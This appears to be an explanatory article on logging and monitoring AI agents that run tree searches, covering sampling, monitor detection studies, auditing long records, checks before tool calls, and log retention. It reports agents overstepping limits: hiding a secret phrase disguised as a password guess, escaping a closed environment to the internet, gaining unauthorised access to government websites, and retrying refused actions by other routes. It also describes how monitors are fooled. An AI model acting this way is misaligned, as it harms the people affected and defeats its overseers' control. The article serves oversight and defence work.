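OpenAI's monitoring includes a random check of this sort. The reviewer model gets 5% of the activity that the first layer clears. If the same kind of act slips past the first layer 60 times, there is a 95% chance that the reviewer gets at least one instance. All activity from frontier training runs and from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, goes straight to the reviewer.

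For a tree search, a sensible compromise would be to read the returned path, every branch that used a tool and a truly random sample of the rest. If the evaluator's scores determine which discarded thoughts the monitor reads, the monitor will miss any kind of misbehaviour that the evaluator consistently scores low.

### How well models read long records

The calculation depends on a monitor recognising a harmful thought when it reads one. METR tested something close to this by giving an agent an ordinary software task and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security hole. The monitors were told only about the main task. Against GPT-5, they caught 52% of successful side tasks on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. METR's opening summary puts the gain at over 50 percentage points, which doesn't match these detailed results. Access to the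 reasoning helped much less for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because monitors already caught that model most of the time without it.

When monitors made mistakes, they had often noticed the suspicious action but explained it away. GPT-4o saw an agent run a tool that looks for ways to break into a Linux system and reasoned that this could be part of extracting the password the main task asked for. In another run, an agent had to hide a phrase in its notes file. It added the phrase disguised as a password guess, searched the file to check that it was there, and added it again. A GPT-5 monitor without access to the reasoning gave the run a suspicion score of 0.03, below the threshold of 0.12. METR calls this work early. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and few of the agents tried anything clever.

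In a newer result, by contrast, a monitor did worse when it could read the reasoning. In an AISI simulation that Exame reports, GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of them when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. AISI suggests that models from one family may share blind spots. Another possibility is that the reasoning persuaded the monitor. A monitor might accept justifications like those in AISI's Mythos 5 investigation, in which the model wrongly treated its real targets as simulated and never made the opposite mistake.

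*Monitoring Monitorability* found that access to reasoning helped in most settings, so the AISI result is more a warning than a general rule. As a precaution, an overseer could have the monitor judge the actions alone first, then with the reasoning, and raise an alarm if it finds a problem either time. On the AISI records, this would have missed at most 19%, but it would have produced more false alarms. Giving the monitor more computation may also help. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a weak monitor oversaw a strong agent better when it reasoned for longer, and that the improvement was larger when it could read the agent's chain of thought.

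*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of models on long records, collected 1,243 failed runs by web-search agents using eight openly available models. The average run had 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, of which 49,100 were text returned by tools and 15,300 were the agent's reasoning. For each run, human annotators recorded the cause of the failure, a suitable repair, and the earliest step that established the failure. An auditor model then had to find all three, without access to the web or the correct answer.

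With GPT-5.5 as the auditor, the best existing method got everything right in 26.6% of cases. Liang and colleagues' own method, also called SearchAuditor, reached 32.3% and placed the error within the annotators' accepted range 58.7% of the time. It audits the same record three times: as a whole, backwards from requirements that the agent never verified, and step by step in order. A further model call then returns to the original messages around each suspected step and chooses between the diagnoses on the evidence, so one audit can prevail over the other two.

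This test was easy in some ways, because the auditors knew that every run had failed, the models' reasoning was visible, and Liang and colleagues left out failures that no one could diagnose from the record. But the auditors also had to identify the correct step, cause and repair, which is more than an overseer needs to send a run to a human. The test included no successful runs, so it doesn't measure how often such an auditor would find fault with a sound one.

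A tree would also contain the evaluator's choices, which these records don't have, so an auditor would have to judge those as well as the model's steps. The backward audit would probably adapt best to a tree. The auditor could start from the returned answer, go up the path, and compare each chosen thought with the siblings that the program dropped. AISI has released two open-source tools for evaluators who read agent transcripts, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps them find passages that need a close look and check their interpretation against the original text.

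### Before a branch uses a tool

If the branches contain only text, an overseer loses little by reading the log after the search ends. If branches can run code or send messages, reading the log afterwards may be too late, because pruning a branch doesn't undo its actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes a core approach to oversight in which monitors block an agent's actions before they cause harm. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that the monitor is typically another frontier agent, which reads the actions and the reasoning text used to plan them.

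Random sampling is unsuitable here because a monitor that checked 20 of 85 actions would let the other 65 run unread. Every tool call that could affect something outside the branch needs a check before it runs. Harmless calls, such as reading a file in a private copy of the workspace, could run without one.

Periodic checks also leave gaps. For frontier training runs and internal Codex use, OpenAI's reviewer reads the record at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work. The company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. Five parallel branches that each call a tool every ten seconds would make 900 calls in that time. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to detect a model that had reached the internet from a closed environment. A person began reviewing the case three minutes later, which is fast for an investigation but too slow to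 stop the model's first action.

A monitor that checks one branch at a time can miss a pattern across several. Arora suggests that a system should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is denied access and then tries another way. In a tree search, one branch might be refused, the program might drop it, and a sibling might then get in by a different route. The monitor would have to read both branches to see the retry, so the check before a tool call should include earlier refusals anywhere in the tree. The agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated through an improvised message board, which is another reason to read records from several agents together.

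The log should keep blocked branches and mark them as blocked. Otherwise the monitor helps select which branches survive, out of the overseer's sight, and the only misbehaviour left may be the kind that the written reasoning doesn't reveal. Blocking also limits research because, as OpenAI points out, once a safeguard stops an action, no one can observe what the model would have done next.

### Cost, privacy and how long to keep the log

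Saving the text a model writes takes little storage. Even the Monte Carlo search that wrote 59,000 tokens per competition problem would produce only about 240 gigabytes of text for a million problems. Prompts take more space if the program saves each one separately. The 88-thought search, for example, could repeat a 10,000-token task description in 11 generator calls and 264 evaluator calls, which adds up to 2.75 million tokens. The program can avoid this by saving shared text once and recording which pieces went into each prompt.

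Srikumar and Nguyen are less optimistic about large deployments. They argue that for a bank whose agents check new clients, retaining and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive. The data is also split among several companies that don't share it. Reading it as it arrives adds to the expense, and they cite Anthropic's finding that classifiers checking outputs in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

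Delaying the review of a system's records can also be expensive. After OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to government websites, the company began reviewing vast amounts of data to establish the extent of the breaches, reportedly at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

A search log can also expose more about a user than a single transcript. Discarded thoughts may include guesses the system never used, such as that a customer is ill or in debt. A developer could let automated monitors read the full log, give human reviewers only flagged passages, and remove names before using the rest for research.

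Deleting the text quickly would protect privacy further, but incidents can take months to surface. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to examine. One compromise is to keep records longer for branches that used outside tools than for branches that contained only text.

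### What current guidance asks for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeats Korbak and colleagues' advice to measure monitorability, publish the results and act on them. It also asks developers, other things being equal, not to train chains of thought to look nice. It allows exceptions such as process supervision, in which developers reward individual reasoning steps. This may improve safety even though it puts training pressure on the chain of thought.

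AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A search log would count as evidence. The primer also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. On the day the primer was published, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's tests, some faster than they had expected.

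Governments have mostly offered advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute wants to develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards, not to impose requirements. In the United States, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices in October 2026 for handling incidents during training and evaluation. According to TechRadar, the practices list four places to monitor: the model, the program around it, the computer it runs on and the network. In a tree search, the program around the model keeps or drops branches, so the search log would come from that program.

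The article's author, who co-founded the security company Mitiga and so has a commercial interest in the subject, argues that the list should also include the accounts and access tokens that agents use. The suggestion is useful for tree search. If each branch had its own short-lived credentials, an investigator could use outside services' records to tell which branch had done what, and compare those records with the developer's log.

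Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, according to *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026). This duty may apply before anyone has agreed how to meet it, since a NIST report that Gauci summarises found no validated methods, agreed metrics or standard processes for monitoring AI systems in use.
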